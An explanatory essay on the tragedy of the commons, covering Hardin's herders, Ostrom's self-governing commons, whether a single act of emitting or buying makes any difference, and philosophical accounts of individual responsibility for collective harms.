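# The tragedy of the commons and the duty to coordinate when there is no effective agreement

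## What is a tragedy of the commons, and when is there no effective agreement?

In a tragedy of the commons, several parties share something, and each does better by using more of it whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had used less. The usual example is a pasture where many herders graze their animals. Fisheries, forests and the atmosphere can raise the same problem on a larger scale, and perhaps races between companies developing artificial intelligence can too. A "commons" here is any resource or condition that many parties share and that nobody can easily stop the others from using or damaging.

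Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, adds two conditions. The resource must be "subtractable", meaning that use can deplete it and in the worst case destroy it, and no single user takes enough to threaten it alone. The damage is an aggregate harm, which results only from many users' contributions together.

### The pasture

In an 1833 lecture on population, the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted", and the ground so much barer than in the enclosures beside it. The magazine The Land reprints the passage. Lloyd answered that a farmer who puts more cattle into his own fully stocked field gains nothing, because the new animals eat what the old ones would have eaten. On a common, the loss is spread across everyone's cattle in proportion to their number, so the man who added to his herd bears only a small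 part of it. Lloyd thought that both field and common have a "point of saturation", past which a prudent man adds no more cattle, but that this point comes later on the common.

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin adopted the example in "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 article in the journal *Science*, and gave it its name and a harsher ending. His herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He would receive all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen would share the loss from overgrazing, so he would bear only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, then another, and every other herdsman does the same. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

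Hardin's figures do not quite produce a tragedy. If an animal brings its owner a gain of 1 and the herders a combined loss of 1, the group breaks even. The group loses only if the combined loss is larger than the owner's gain.

Ten herders share a pasture, and each can add one cow. Each added cow brings its owner a benefit of 1 and does 2 worth of damage to the pasture, which the ten herders bear equally, at 0.2 each. A herder who adds a cow therefore nets 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, while her nine neighbours lose 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total. If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 from her own cow but loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 from the combined damage, so each ends at −1, whereas each would have stayed at 0 if nobody had added one.

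Adding a cow leaves her 0.8 better off whatever the neighbours do. If *k* of them have each added one, she gets 0.8 − 0.2*k* by adding one too and −0.2*k* by holding back. More generally, let *b* be the gain to the owner, *c* the total cost and *n* the number of users who bear it equally. The tragedy arises when *c*/*n* < *b* < *c*, that is, when the gain is larger than the owner's share of the cost but smaller than the whole cost. Lloyd's two points of saturation follow from this. If each further cow brings in less than the one before, a sole owner stops when the next would bring less than 2, while one herder among ten keeps adding cows until the next would bring less than 0.2.

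### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance problem

The ten herders are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which not cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the others do, though all prefer that all cooperate. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, though both would do better if both kept silent. Here are one herder's results, on the simplifying assumption that her nine neighbours all do the same thing:

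| | The other nine hold back | The other nine each add a cow |
|---|---|---|
| **She holds back** | 0 | −1.8 |
| **She adds a cow** | +0.8 | −1 |

In both columns the lower figure of the table is the better one for her. Learning what her neighbours intend would change nothing.

Real herders often care about more than milk and meat. Johnson lists ethical scruples, standing in the community and fear of retaliation among the motives that Hardin's model leaves out. Suppose, then, that this herder would be ashamed to add a cow while all her neighbours were holding back, and that the shame weighs on her as much as a loss of 1. If they add cows too, she feels none. One entry changes:

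| | The other nine hold back | The other nine each add a cow |
|---|---|---|
| **She holds back** | 0 | −1.8 |
| **She adds a cow** | −0.2 | −1 |

If all ten herders feel this way, they have an assurance problem, in which each prefers to cooperate if the others will, but not otherwise. The pasture can still be ruined, because a herder who expects the others to add cows will add one too. But if all ten hold back, none has a reason to add a cow.

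The two problems need different remedies. In an assurance problem, the users mainly need confidence in one another, which a credible promise or a visible example may supply. If the herder thinks that the other nine will either all hold back or all add cows, she does better by holding back only when she is more than 80 per cent sure that they will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, even complete confidence does not help, because she gains most by adding a cow when she is certain that nobody else will. The users have to change the payoffs instead. A fine of more than 0.8 on each extra cow would be enough, since holding back would then be her better choice in both columns.

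The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because in both a user who is overgrazing can say that the others do it too. They differ in what she would do if she knew that the others had stopped. People who contribute more when others do, and less when they do not, are called conditional cooperators, and laboratory experiments have tried to find out how common they are.

### Gradual harms and harms with a threshold

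In the example so far, every cow does the same damage, but many shared harms build up less evenly. Stein (2022), in *Environmental Justice and the Tragedy of the Commons*, points out that overuse may do little until the total reaches what he calls a "catastrophic breakpoint". Such a threshold is the total contribution at which a harm begins or jumps in size. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's 2012 outlook, which Stein cites, possible thresholds appear to be widespread in biodiversity loss and make its course hard to predict.

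The ten herders can also face a threshold. Suppose the pasture can carry five extra cows without damage, but the sixth ruins it and makes every herder lose 2. If all ten add a cow, each ends at 1 − 2 = −1, as before, but the effect of each cow now depends on when it is added. The first five owners each gain 1 and harm nobody. The sixth gains 1 but makes every herder, including herself, lose 2. The last four each gain 1 and do no further damage, because the pasture is already ruined.

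A herder who knows that five extra cows are already grazing therefore has a selfish reason to keep hers at home, which she never has when the harm is gradual. If six are already grazing, she has no reason, selfish or otherwise, to keep hers at home to protect the grass. Usually nobody knows the number. If the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the ten cows, each cow has a one-in-ten chance of making every herder lose 2. That is an expected loss of 0.2 for each herder, so the figures are the same as in the gradual case.

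Stein's main concern is delay. Hardin's herders feel the effects of overgrazing soon enough to connect them with what they did. A property developer who builds on Florida wetlands may not, and the degraded water may harm his grandchildren instead. Stein writes that the developer's calculation shows "only benefits". This is worse than Hardin's case in one respect, because the herders are ruining their own pasture and would all be better off with an agreement to stop. Users whose damage falls on people not yet born lack that motive, so any agreement between them has to rest on concern for others.

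### Commons that did not end in ruin

Critics of Hardin objected that few historical pastures resembled his. *The Tragedy of Limitless Growth* (MacLellan, 2015) recounts John Frow's version of the objection, which draws on E. P. Thompson's research. Frow argued that English farming communities before industrialisation allotted grazing by intricate manorial customs, and that their commons were destroyed by the pressure of capitalist agriculture and political power, not by sharing. MacLellan thinks such critics mistake Hardin's target, which he reads as Adam Smith's theory of markets rather than shared property. Hardin later conceded that he should have called his 1968 article the tragedy of the *unmanaged* commons.

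The political scientist Elinor Ostrom assembled the best-known evidence that users can manage shared resources themselves. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined long-lasting shared resources whose users upheld their own rules: mountain meadows and forests in the Swiss village of Törbel and in three Japanese villages, irrigation systems around Valencia, Murcia, Orihuela and Alicante in Spain, and Philippine irrigation communities known as *zanjeras*.

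Törbel is the closest of these to Lloyd's pasture. Its rules for shared land go back to at least 1483, according to House of Switzerland's *The Swiss village that changed ecology*. The anthropologist Robert Netting, who did the original fieldwork there, reports in *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (1976) that the inhabitants held alpine pasture, forest, water and access routes in common, while individuals owned arable land, meadows and buildings. In many Swiss communities, the number of animals a household could graze on the alp in summer depended on how many it could feed through the winter. Such a rule limits the size of each herd, and neighbours can check it by counting the animals.

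Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from her cases. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends. The rules suit local conditions, and what users may take fits what they contribute. Most people bound by the rules can help change them. Monitors are users or answer to the users. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences. There is a cheap way to settle disputes. Outside authorities leave the users free to organise. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small organisations sit inside larger ones. The list includes neither a government overseer nor division into private plots, the two remedies that most readers had taken from Hardin.

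Ostrom chose these cases because they had endured, so they show that self-government is possible but not how often it works. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom (2000) writes that many local communities have governed their resources successfully over long periods while others have failed to prevent overuse, and she criticises the conventional theory for predicting that all of them will fail. The evidence for durability is solid in Switzerland, where Haller et al. find that commoners' organisations have managed alpine pastures and forests for several centuries. But clear boundaries also keep people out, and in parts of Switzerland poorer residents without full rights, the *Hintersassen*, could use the common land only a little or not at all.

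With the same payoffs and no rules, the ten herders will still overgraze. Ostrom corrected the belief that people who share a pasture must remain in that position. The tragedy comes from the lack of rules, not from sharing alone.

### Effective agreement, and two possible duties

Johnson makes the absence of rules part of the definition. He calls users of a commons "independent" when they have no collective agreement about its use and merely tolerate one another. They may still guess what the others will do and adjust to it.

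An *effective agreement* is an arrangement, formal or informal, that gives each party good reason to expect the others to limit their use. An unwritten custom is enough if every herder in a valley keeps it. There is no effective agreement when nobody has proposed terms, when the parties have accepted terms that nobody checks, even in a signed document, or when they have announced good intentions that each can drop at will. An agreement can be effective in this sense and still set too loose a limit, since ten herders may all keep to a limit that wears out the grass.

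Johnson's requirement is somewhat stricter. He writes that every successful agreement combines rules with monitoring and sanctions for those who break them. These change what each user stands to gain, which makes users more confident that others will match their restraint. His examples are mostly public measures such as green taxes, emission laws and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The requirement seems right for a prisoner's dilemma, since a promise leaves the temptation of 0.8 unchanged. It is probably too strong for an assurance problem, because users who want to hold back as long as the others do may need only to see that the others are doing it.

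An agreement can also be worth having when it leaves some users out. If six of the ten herders hold back and the other four each add a cow, the six end at −0.8, which beats the −1 that everyone gets when all ten add one. If only five held back, they would end at −1 and gain nothing. This assumes that the four outsiders stop at one cow each. On an open pasture, they might well add more to eat the grass that the six have spared, which would erase the benefit. Johnson observes that other commons are less prone to this problem: when one person emits less carbon dioxide, nobody else gains a reason to emit more.

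Once an effective agreement is in place, the ethics are fairly simple. A user who breaks it is free riding, because she benefits from the others' sacrifices without making her own, and few people would defend her. It is harder to say what a herder should do when a crowded pasture has no rules. She has two possible duties. A *duty of restraint* would require her to limit her own contribution to the harm whether or not others limit theirs. A *duty to seek agreement* would require her to help bring about and support an effective agreement.

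She might keep her cow at home and never raise the matter, or she might add the cow but spend her evenings persuading the village to adopt a quota. If the other nine go on adding cows, she loses 0.8 by holding back and spares them a total of 1.8. An agreement that all ten kept would leave them better off by 10 in total, but she cannot produce it alone, and her efforts may fail. Johnson holds that she has a duty to work for an agreement but not to hold back alone. He rejects what he takes to be the common view, that she must do her part regardless of what the others do. The question in dispute is whether, before any agreement exists, she has a duty to hold back alone, a duty to work for an agreement, both or neither.

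## Does one contribution to a shared harm make any difference?

When one of ten herders sharing a pasture adds a cow, her neighbours lose 1.8 between them, and they can see whose cow is eating the grass. Most shared harms have far more contributors. Someone who burns a gallon of petrol adds to a stock of carbon dioxide that has been building up since the start of the industrial era, and no scientist could identify a storm that her gallon caused. If the gallon harms nobody, a duty to hold back alone loses its most obvious justification, that doing so spares somebody harm.

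### The Sunday drive

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave the best-known argument that a single contribution to a shared harm hurts nobody. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he imagines driving a gas-guzzling SUV on a Sunday afternoon just for pleasure. He goes through the moral principles that might forbid the drive and concludes that none of them gives individuals an obligation to cut their emissions. Freiman (2024) observes that he offers no general account of why the obligation is missing, only objections to the arguments for it. Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion therefore depends on whether he has considered all of those arguments.

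One principle on the list is that we must not perform acts that cause harm to others. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts it for the sake of argument but denies that the drive causes any. He argues that the drive is neither necessary for climate change, which will happen without it, nor sufficient, because small quantities of greenhouse gas do nothing by themselves. He compares it to pouring a quart of water into a river that torrential rain is about to flood. Even if his exhaust warmed the planet by an infinitesimal amount, warming hurts people only through storms, floods, droughts and heatwaves, and nobody can trace one of those to his drive.

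In proportion, a gallon's worth of carbon dioxide adds as much to the atmosphere as one drop from an eye-dropper adds to a flood one metre deep, covering an area more than 40 times the size of Vatican City (Vance 2025, *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*).

An act can be plainly wrong even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a harm. Suppose several people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and a passer-by joins them although they are strong enough to manage without him. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that the passer-by does wrong. He counts joining in as a cause of the death because it is unusual and the passer-by intends the result. He does not count a Sunday drive as a cause of harm, because it is ordinary and the driver intends only to enjoy himself.

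Sinnott-Armstrong still sees a role for the driver in addressing climate change. In his view, "it is better to enjoy your Sunday driving while working to change the law", which is close to Johnson's position on the commons. According to a lecturer's outline of *It's Not My Fault*, he also concedes that leaving the car at home may be morally better and that people who do so deserve praise.

### Is climate harm emergent?

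Thirteen years later, Sinnott-Armstrong restated the argument with Ewan Kingston in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong 2018). "Joyguzzling" is their word for the Sunday drive. They hold that there is no moral requirement to refrain from emitting "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas just for enjoyment.

Their main addition is the claim that climate harm is emergent, meaning that it is a property of a whole that none of the parts has. Oil is slimy, but no molecule of oil is even slightly slimy. In the same way, they argue, large groups of greenhouse gas molecules make the climate more dangerous, but no single molecule causes any part of the danger. They also compare the drive to plucking one hair, which never makes a person bald.

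The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answered them in a blog post, *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020). He grants that a single molecule in a vacuum harms nobody, but points out that drivers add their molecules to an atmosphere that already holds many. A part can lack a property and still change whether the whole has it. Water needs at least 275 molecules to form the crystal structure of ice, so the 275th makes a difference even though no single molecule is icy.

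He also imagines a device that puts a chosen number of oil molecules into an engine. The engine fails with very few molecules and runs with enough, so there must be a lowest number at which it runs or, if luck plays a part, a range over which each extra molecule improves its chances. This seems right about engines, which either fail or do not, but less obviously right about baldness, because the word "bald" has no exact boundary. So emergence alone does not show that single contributions are harmless, and the argument has to depend on the vagueness of the harm.

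In *Don't Join the Joyride* (*Etikk i praksis*, 2019), Skjerve and Lavik complain that the debate has failed to distinguish different kinds of cases. In a "drop-in-the-ocean" case, each act does a real but tiny harm. They think we have a duty not to do such an act when it has no significant benefit, just as it is wrong to pinch someone's finger for a second for no reason. In an "overkill" case, the harm will happen whatever the agent does. They deny that emissions are like this, because nobody knows that the climate has passed the point of no return or that voters will never choose serious cuts.

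The remaining possibility is a threshold case, in which any one act is very unlikely to make a difference. Skjerve and Lavik accept for the sake of argument that the drive is such a case and still find a duty. Their example is a pharmacist who sells his entire stock of Sudafed, a decongestant, to two customers he suspects will make methamphetamine from it. They think he acts wrongly even though he does not intend the drug to be made, selling Sudafed is his ordinary business, and the next drugstore would have served the customers.

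Most readers will probably agree about the pharmacist. But unlike the Sunday driver, he knowingly supplies two particular people with the means for a crime, so the judgement may not apply to the drive. Even if it does, the example doesn't undermine Sinnott-Armstrong's premise that the drive makes no difference, because it suggests only that an act can be wrong without making one.

### The expected effect

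Other critics dispute the premise that a single contribution makes no difference. Even if an act will probably change nothing, it may have a small chance of changing a great deal. Its *expected* effect is the possible effect multiplied by the probability of producing it. Parfit (1981) applied this to voting. On one estimate, an American's vote had a one-in-100-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and the result would affect every American. With a population of around 230 million at the time, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was about 2.3 times what that candidate's victory would bring the average citizen, minus the trouble of going to the polls.

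Kagan (2011) developed the idea in "Do I Make a Difference?", and his example of buying a chicken is now the standard one. The example has four steps.

1. A butcher does not order a new chicken each time he sells one. He orders 25 whenever he has sold 25.
2. Of every 25 purchases, 24 therefore change nothing. The farm raises and kills the same number of birds with or without them.
3. The 25th purchase triggers an order for 25 more.
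4. A customer who cannot tell where the count stands has a 1/25 chance of making that purchase, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

The size of the batch does not affect the expected outcome. According to a summary of Kagan's paper in *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011), that outcome is 1/*N* × *N*, which equals 1 for any batch size *N*. The pasture with a hidden threshold worked in the same way.

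Kagan calls these "triggering" cases. Most customers kill no chickens and an unlucky few are responsible for 25 each, so he is not claiming that each customer kills one. But nobody knows in advance which group she will be in, and people ordinarily think that a risk counts against an act even if nothing comes of it. Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, gives the example of dumping toxic waste near a town, knowing that it will very probably never reach the water supply. Doing so can be negligent or reckless even if nobody is poisoned.

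### Buffers and timing

Calculating the expected effect of one purchase requires the right probability. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that Kagan, Parfit and others commit the "average effects fallacy" in their versions of the expected-effect answer. He says they divide the total effect of all purchases by the number of purchases and treat the result as the expected effect of one more. Real supply chains have slack, which can make the chance that one purchase triggers anything much smaller than one in *N*.

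Suppose a supermarket stocks 150 chickens a week and throws away what it does not sell. Its weekly sales have always been between 105 and 120, and it would cut its order by 25 only if they fell below 100. A customer who decides not to buy a chicken makes a difference only in a week when sales would otherwise have been exactly 100. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, her decision reduces the order by an expected 25/10,000, or 0.0025 of a chicken, compared with Kagan's figure of one chicken.

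Buffers can also raise the chance that one purchase changes the supermarket's order. If sales hover around 100, the chance might be one in ten, and the expected effect 2.5 chickens. Over the long run, supermarkets order more when people buy more, so a chance below one in 25 at some levels of sales must be balanced by a higher chance at others. Someone who knows nothing about her supermarket should therefore arrive at roughly Kagan's answer. Budolfson's objection is strongest against a customer who has good reason to think that sales are nowhere near a trigger, and how often shoppers have such a reason is an empirical question.

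He makes a different objection about the climate in an unpublished manuscript that Vance quotes. Even if someone's drive this week did push the climate over a tipping point, other people's emissions would have pushed it over almost immediately had she stayed at home. The gallon produces about 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The world emits some 36 billion tonnes a year, so her staying at home would have delayed the tipping point by only about eight millionths of a second.

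If the butcher in the earlier example throws nothing away and his count stands at 12 when a customer decides not to buy, the next order and every order after it will go out one sale later. The customer's decision may also do more than delay orders. When the shop finally closes, it will have sold one chicken fewer, and there is a one-in-25 chance that it will have placed one order fewer.

Cullity makes the corresponding point about temperature. More people will suffer if warming peaks at 5 degrees than if it peaks at 2. If the peak rises from 2 to 5 in steps of a billionth of a degree, most steps may add no harm, but some must, or the total could never grow. A person who emits less lowers the peak very slightly and so has some chance of preventing one of the harmful steps. If temperatures never peak, the same reasoning applies to this century's average temperature and the harm done in the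 next century.

This reply seems correct, provided her restraint lowers the total. It may lower it by less than she thinks, because when she buys less petrol, its price falls very slightly, and somebody else may burn some of what she didn't buy.

### Harms that may have no trigger

The philosopher Julia Nefsky raised a more radical objection in 2011, arguing that in some cases "no single act serves as a trigger". Vance illustrates this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each turn a dial once, and each turn raises the current through their victim by an amount too small to feel. After a thousand turns he is in agony. By stipulation, no two neighbouring settings feel different to him, so there is no single turn at which he begins to notice the current.

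If Nefsky is right, no single turn has any chance of making a difference, because the line between mild and severe pain is blurred and one more turn never takes the victim across it. Each turn's expected harm, its chance of making a difference times the size of that difference, is therefore zero. Critics find this hard to accept, because a thousand zeros add up to zero, yet the victim ends up in agony. Vance accepts it but calls it "quite odd". Nefsky has since argued that an act can help to bring about a harm without making a difference to it.

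Kagan holds that every case of collective harm has triggers, including this one. If the experimenters ask the victim after each turn whether he is in pain, he will answer "no" at the first setting and "yes" at the last, so his answer must change at some setting. Parfit thought instead that people can be harmed imperceptibly, so that each turn does a little damage the victim cannot detect. Kagan doubts that this makes sense for pain, which on the usual view is exactly as bad as it feels.

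Nobody has settled this question for pain, but that matters less for harms that consist of countable events, because a person either dies or survives, and a butcher either places an order or does not. It may be hard to say exactly when someone dies, but if many acts together cause a thousand extra deaths, at least one of those acts must have changed the number.

### How much harm do one person's emissions do?

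Cullity uses this point to apply the calculation to the climate. Many of the harms of climate change are deaths, and some come from extra storms and epidemics that would not otherwise have occurred. He therefore thinks that, as emissions increase, harm must either rise in steps or jump about unpredictably. If it rose smoothly, one could argue that each contribution is too small to matter. Harm could be unpredictable if weather is so chaotic that a single drive helps to cause a storm in one place or prevents one in another. Since a warmer world has more dangerous weather overall, the bad effects are more likely than the good ones. In either case, an emission has an expected harm. John Broome, whose "Against Denialism" appeared in the same 2019 issue of *The Monist*, also judges emissions by their expected harm, and calls the opposing view "individual denialism".

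Most estimates of the harm one person does take a share of the total harm. Gesang's *Utilitarianism and Heuristics* gives the formula as (*d*/*e*) × *h*, where *d* is one person's emissions, *e* is all the emissions responsible for climate change and *h* is all the harm climate change will do. John Nolt's 2011 paper on the average American made the approach well known. He put an American's share at about one two-billionth, assumed that four billion people would die or suffer serious harm over the next thousand years, and arrived at two victims per American lifetime. The four billion are about 4 per cent of the people he expected to live in that period, and Cullity objects that Nolt gave no argument for this percentage, on which the result depends. Avram Hiller used Nolt's figure to calculate that a Sunday drive is morally equivalent to "ruining someone's afternoon".

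Cullity tried to put the total on a better footing.

- **Share.** The world emits 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a person in one of the most energy-hungry countries emits 16 to 17 tonnes, again about one two-billionth.
- **Deaths per year.** The World Health Organization attributed 150,000 deaths to climate change in 2000, and the Global Humanitarian Forum, using the same models, attributed 300,000 to it in 2010. Cullity takes the temperature to have risen by half a degree in between, from 0.5 to 1 degree above pre-industrial levels. He extends the trend to 1.8 degrees, where he expects warming to settle if carbon dioxide levels off at 470 parts per million. That gives 540,000 deaths a year.
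- **Duration.** The effects of today's emissions will last for more than a thousand years, so he multiplies by 1,000 and gets 540 million deaths.
- **Result.** One two-billionth of 540 million is 0.27. A lifetime's emissions carry an expected harm of about a quarter of a death, along with some 290 "serious effects", such as somebody needing emergency aid or losing much of their livelihood.

Cullity regards this as a lower bound, because the health figures leave out many kinds of harm and the second degree of warming will probably be worse than the first. But other parts of the calculation raise the result. The 540 million deaths include some due to carbon dioxide that people emitted before he was born. He also makes no allowance for the chance that later generations will remove the gas from the air, because he thinks a threat is no smaller when its targets may find a defence. That may be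 the right way to measure a threat, but an estimate of how many people will actually die should allow for that chance, and over a thousand years the allowance could be large.

A person who emits 16.5 tonnes a year for 80 years emits about 1,300 tonnes in total, so the figures imply about one death for every 5,000 tonnes. The Sunday drive emits 9 kilograms, so it causes an expected 0.009 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0000018 deaths, or roughly one death per 550,000 such drives. If each death takes thirty years of life, the expected loss from one drive is about half an hour.

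The economist Daniel Bressler reached a similar rate with a different method. In "The mortality cost of carbon" (2021), he added temperature-related deaths to a standard model of the climate and the economy. He calculated that emitting 4,434 tonnes in 2020, the lifetime emissions of 3.5 average Americans, would cause one extra death by 2100. His figure and Cullity's are close partly by luck. Bressler counts deaths only up to 2100, while Cullity counts a thousand years of deaths, mostly from hunger and disease. Bressler's central figure also assumes that emissions keep growing and that warming passes 4 degrees this century. With less warming, each tonne would cause fewer deaths.

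These estimates are imprecise, and a critic could reasonably change any of them severalfold, but it would take a much larger change to bring the figure down to zero. Whether the driver should stay at home then depends on whether his pleasure outweighs a small but real expected harm. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong object that if every non-zero harm created a duty, nobody would be allowed to cook food or heat water. Skjerve and Lavik answer that a harm is a reason to be weighed against benefits, and that cooked food is a much larger benefit than a joyride. Cullity himself finds the individual calculation inconclusive, because governments and many others share responsibility for the harm.

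Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, think the dispute may never be settled, and doubt that settling it would change much. People who accept that their emissions do some expected harm often keep driving or eating meat because the harm seems slight compared with the pleasure.

### Where the expected-effect answer holds

The answer works best for greenhouse gases. Long-term warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, the atmosphere isn't cleared each week as supermarket shelves are, and nobody knows where the thresholds for harm lie. The answer also works for a vote in a close election and a purchase from a supplier who keeps little spare stock.

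The expected-harm argument fails when the contributor has good evidence that the total is far from any trigger, as with a vote in a district that one party always wins by a landslide. It also fails for a passer-by who helps push a car that others are certain to move without him, and for a herder who brings a seventh cow to a pasture that the sixth has already ruined. It fails, too, when other people take up exactly what one person leaves. Under a fixed legal cap with tradable permits, for example, a factory that cuts its emissions frees a permit for another factory, so total emissions stay the same. If Nefsky is right, the argument also fails for harms without triggers, though these are probably limited to things without sharp boundaries, such as pain.

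The doubts about triggers also weaken when there are fewer, larger contributors. Other people's buffers will rarely absorb the effect of a fleet that lands a tenth of the catch, and anyone who counts the fish can see roughly how many the fleet takes.

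## Can a contribution be wrong even if it makes no difference?

After the sixth extra cow has ruined the pasture, a seventh herder can still gain 1 by adding hers. She knows that her cow will do no further damage, so she runs no risk of causing the ruin. Many people would still think that she ought not to add it. Philosophers who agree have had to look for the wrong in something other than her cow's effects, and most have looked at how her action relates to what the other herders do.

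### Acts judged as a set

Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. He would have died even if one of them had not fired. If only an act's own effects can make it wrong, neither gunman has done wrong. Parfit (1984) calls this conclusion absurd in *Reasons and Persons*. He proposes that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

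Parfit applies this to the thousand torturers whose single turns nobody can feel. In his own version, the Harmless Torturers, there are also a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turned the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch on every machine once, and the victims suffer as much as before. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he used to. If pain can grow by amounts too small to notice, each torturer adds a little to a thousand people's pain, and in total he inflicts as much as he once did on one victim. If it cannot, the wrong must lie in what the torturers do together.

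Parfit believes in imperceptible pain but prefers not to rely on it, because of a further case. One morning only a single torturer turns up, and the victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as 500 turns would produce. He presses his button once, as he would on an ordinary day and with the same effect, yet many people think he does nothing wrong. Anyone who agrees with them must condemn the ordinary torturers for belonging to a group that tortures.

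However, a group can include people who had nothing to do with the harm. If the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but Astaire played no part in his death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is the two gunmen. This test works less well when ten herders each add a cow on the same morning to a pasture that can carry only five. Any five of them could have saved the grass by holding back, so there are 252 smallest groups and no reason to choose one over another. Parfit has the same difficulty with five rescuers where four would have been enough, and there he relies on what each person knew or had reason to believe.

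Even with the right group, we need a further argument to get from "we together harm them" to "I act wrongly". If one gunman had not fired, the man would still have died. We can blame the gunman for trying to kill, but that explanation no longer relies on the set of acts, and it doesn't cover herders, who are not trying to ruin anything. Parfit (1988) himself later gave up the appeal to sets of acts, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we together do. Often we can appeal to expected effects instead. A gunman who cannot be sure that the other will hit his target runs a serious risk of killing someone, but the seventh herder runs no such risk.

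### Taking part

About 8,000 airmen took part in the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz regards the raids as inhumane and strategically worthless, and uses them to test two common-sense assumptions. These are that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and only if I could have controlled whether it happened. Dresden would still have burned if any one airman had stayed on the ground, so these assumptions imply that none of the ordinary crewmen was accountable for the firestorm.

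Kutz looks instead at what each airman intended, which was to do his part in something the crews were doing together. Kutz calls this a participatory intention. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), the online edition of a chapter from his book *Complicity* (2000), he argues that it makes each bomber accountable for the firebombing as a whole. His account supplies the connection between "we" and "I" that Parfit's lacked, because each airman made the group's project his own.

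Commons users have no such project. A bomber wants the other crews to take part, whereas a herder would rather the other nine kept their animals off the pasture. None of the herders intends to overgraze it, alone or together. Kutz treats such "unstructured" collective harms as a separate problem. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend the principle to cover them, holding that people are blameworthy for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it, whether or not they help cause it.

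This principle would cover herders who can see the grass thinning. But without a shared aim, it is unclear what counts as "participating". If it means only doing what many others do while knowing the combined effect, nearly everyone who heats a house is to blame for climate change. Some people accept that, but it is much less obvious than the guilt of a bomber, which made the principle attractive in the first place.

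Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, argue that responsibility does not depend on causation. They imagine a machine that will kill a man called Vic if at least 51 of 100 voters choose his execution. After the vote, the machine shuffles the votes and counts them until it has found 51 for one side. Suppose 75 people vote for death. The machine never counts 24 of their votes, and those votes do no more to kill Vic than the votes to spare him. Yet the 24 people who cast them seem exactly as responsible for his death as the other 51. Persson and Savulescu conclude that blame depends on what people intend and believe when they act. They hold that every herder who went on grazing as before is equally responsible for an overgrazed pasture, even if his restraint would not have saved it.

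The judgement about the voters is hard to reject, but they chose Vic's death, whereas the herders did not choose the loss of the grass. A vote also helps make up a majority, whether or not anyone counts it. That might be enough for blame on Torpman's view in *Responsibility-based reasons to act in collective impact cases*, which ties blame to a contribution but allows it to be "constitutive" as well as causal.

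The application to herders has another weakness. Persson and Savulescu say that where each herder's effect is negligible, his only reason to cut down is that it would be unfair to profit from others' sacrifices, and that he has this reason only if he thinks enough others will cut down. A herder who correctly expects nobody to cut down therefore has no reason to do so himself, but he is still fully responsible for the result. It is hard to say what he should have done differently, at least in how he grazed his cows.

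### Fairness, and what if everyone did it?

A passenger who does not pay her fare harms nobody if the bus has empty seats and would have run without her. Cullity says that she still acts unfairly, because the service depends on other people paying and she makes an exception of herself. He regards such free riding as one instance of a broader failure to join in something worthwhile that a group is already doing. The group need not be organised. People who give to an internet appeal for a sick child's operation may never have heard of one another, but others still have a reason to give.

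Cullity's account also explains how a person can have a strong reason to contribute even when her own effect is tiny. Suppose a thousand people could remove a threat to someone by each giving up an afternoon. If the threatened person asked one of them to remove a thousandth of the threat alone, she might reasonably refuse. If he asks all thousand to remove it together, she has to explain why she will not give up an afternoon *with the others*, which is harder. Cullity thinks she cannot justify refusing on the grounds that her share of the benefit is only a thousandth, just as one of twenty people who could together rescue a man from a fire may not make only a twentieth of the effort.

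Parfit doubted that an appeal to fairness would succeed if contributions really made no difference. He argued that if my failure to contribute is no worse for anyone, I am not profiting at anyone's expense. But it seems that not contributing can still be unfair. A passenger who rides without paying gains from an arrangement that the others' fares pay for, and they can object to her special treatment even though it leaves them no worse off.

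Adding a cow is harder to object to as free riding when the pasture has no rules. Cullity insists that concerns about free riding give us no reason to do our share of something the group ought to be doing but is not. He and his friends may have good reason to make the film they have often talked about, but if they are not making it, he has no reason to take his camera to the studio and start alone. Similarly, if every other herder is adding cows, a herder who adds hers is not exploiting anyone's restraint.

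A partial effort may be enough to change this. Cullity points to people who already pay to offset their carbon emissions. He calculates that 400,000 people who each spend about $500 a year on offsets can expect to prevent 100,000 deaths. He concludes that most well-off people act wrongly in not joining them. He assumes that some offsetting schemes do reduce the carbon dioxide in the air.

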